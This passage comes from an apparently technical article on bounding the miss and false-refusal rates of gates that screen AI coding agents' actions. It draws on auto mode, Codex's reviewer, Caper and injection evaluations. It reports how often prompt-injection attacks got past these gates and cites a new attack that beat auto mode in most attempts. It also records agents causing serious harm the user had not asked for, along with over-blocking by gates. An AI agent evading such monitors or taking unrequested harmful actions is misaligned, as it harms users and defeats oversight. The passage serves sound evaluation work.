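| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The correlation cannot be estimated from data with no successes. The safe figure is 4.1 percent, which holds for any correlation as long as the scenarios themselves are independent.

Neither figure bounds the gate's miss rate. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average, or about 2 times in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The agents resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the gate had almost nothing to block.

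A gate's miss rate is easier to see when the agent is more vulnerable. The same evaluation included GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Attacks succeeded in about 137 of 720 attempts with full access and 42 of 720 with Codex's automatic reviewer. The reviewer seems to have stopped roughly 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. (OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.)

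### Cases that do not represent real use

An audit's bound applies only to cases like those audited. PolicyGate permitted none of the roughly 528 harmful actions with moderate confounding, so an audit of those cases would have bounded its miss rate below 0.6 percent. However, it permitted 62 percent of harmful actions under adversarial confounding.

Once engineers have used a set of test cases to repair a gate, its score on that set mainly shows that the repairs worked, so the next audit needs cases the engineers have never seen. Bhardwaj and colleagues used deliberately damaged work to find weaknesses in their gates, repaired the gates and tested them again. The repaired gates accepted none of 209 damaged items, which gave an upper bound of 1.8 percent by the researchers' method. The researchers then froze the gates and damaged the work in new ways, and the gates accepted 23.3 percent of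 the newly damaged items.

Anthropic followed this principle in part in its work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. On the unseen set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. At those rates, an initial miss rate of 12 percent would fall to about 7.8 percent. Anthropic's headline figure, a fall from 12 to 7 percent, combines the unseen attacks with the shared ones. Anthropic does not give the size of either set, so readers cannot calculate a confidence bound.

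The published miss rates for auto mode vary widely with the choice of cases:

| Test cases | Source | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic, March | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks, after strengthening | Anthropic, August | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic, August | 11% |
| Real dangerous actions | Anthropic, March | 17% |
| Ambiguous instructions | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

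The classifier changed between some of these tests, but differences in the test cases probably explain most of the range. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the two reflect different workloads. Their tasks concentrate on the distinction that is hardest for auto mode, between what the user wanted and what the user authorized, whereas obviously dangerous commands are an easier test.

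Their 95 percent interval, from 73.8 to 87.4 percent, is far from all the other estimates. An operator whose users often give vague instructions should expect a miss rate closer to theirs, though nobody has measured how common such instructions are among the dangerous cases.

Attackers are a harder problem because they can look for cases outside the test set. The 72 injection scenarios were optimized against an older Claude model that was not among those tested. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a new attack that succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. This is compatible with the upper bound of 4.1 percent, which applies to scenarios drawn in the same way as the original 72. No bound of this kind limits what a determined attacker can find. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence has a non-zero miss rate.

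Records from live use avoid artificial cases but have other selection problems. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures are also shares of sessions that contained harm, so they do not show how many harmful actions the gate stopped.

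Live records are better suited to bounding the per-execution rate, because the operator can label a random sample of the actions the gate permitted.

### Measuring refusals as well

A gate that refuses everything passes any audit of harmful cases, so the operator should also test the gate on cases known to be safe and report the share it refuses.

A miss rate doesn't measure how often a gate blocks safe actions, as auto mode's two stages show. The fast filter alone missed far fewer dangerous actions than both stages together, but it would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 real calls instead of about 40. Anthropic accepted more misses to lower the refusal rate. With 40 wrong refusals, the 95 percent upper bound on that rate is about 0.5 percent.

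The August article gives no false refusal rate for the 1,053 commands, the injection attempts or the Apollo attacks. It mentions that about 10 percent of sessions at one company, Gusto, include a block. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. These figures combine justified and unjustified blocks, so none is a false refusal rate.

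In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors with matched pairs of tasks. They created 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a gate that checks only the command cannot distinguish them. Their gate, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and bases its decision on what changed.

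| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 71.6% | none |
| Auto mode, with a different classifier model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper without the observed effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Results on the safe twins show that the gate in the third row avoided harm mostly by blocking commands whether they were dangerous or not. Without the twins, that row would look like a large improvement on the second. The auto mode row does not measure the product, because Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI.

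The first column also differs from a miss rate, because more than a quarter of the dangerous tasks ended without harm even without a gate. Caper's 8 harmful outcomes in 102 tasks give an upper bound of about 14 percent, and its one blocked twin gives an upper bound of about 4.6 percent. Both bounds assume that the tasks are independent, but Wu and colleagues built all 102 pairs from 13 projects, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

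*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* scores reviewers by averaging the share of wrong patches they reject and the share of correct patches they accept. Refusing everything and permitting everything both score 50 percent, so neither extreme looks good. But the score gives false acceptances and false rejections equal weight, which is rarely right when one of them can destroy a database. It is safer to publish both error rates and let the operator decide how much each error matters.

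With both rates, the operator can also calculate the per-execution rate for real traffic, which usually contains a much smaller share of harmful cases than an audit set. Suppose a reviewer accepts 10 percent of wrong patches and 90 percent of correct ones. In a test set that is half wrong, 10 percent of the accepted patches are wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* estimates that 16.7 percent of incoming patches are wrong in one large collection. At that rate, about 2.2 percent of the accepted patches would be wrong.
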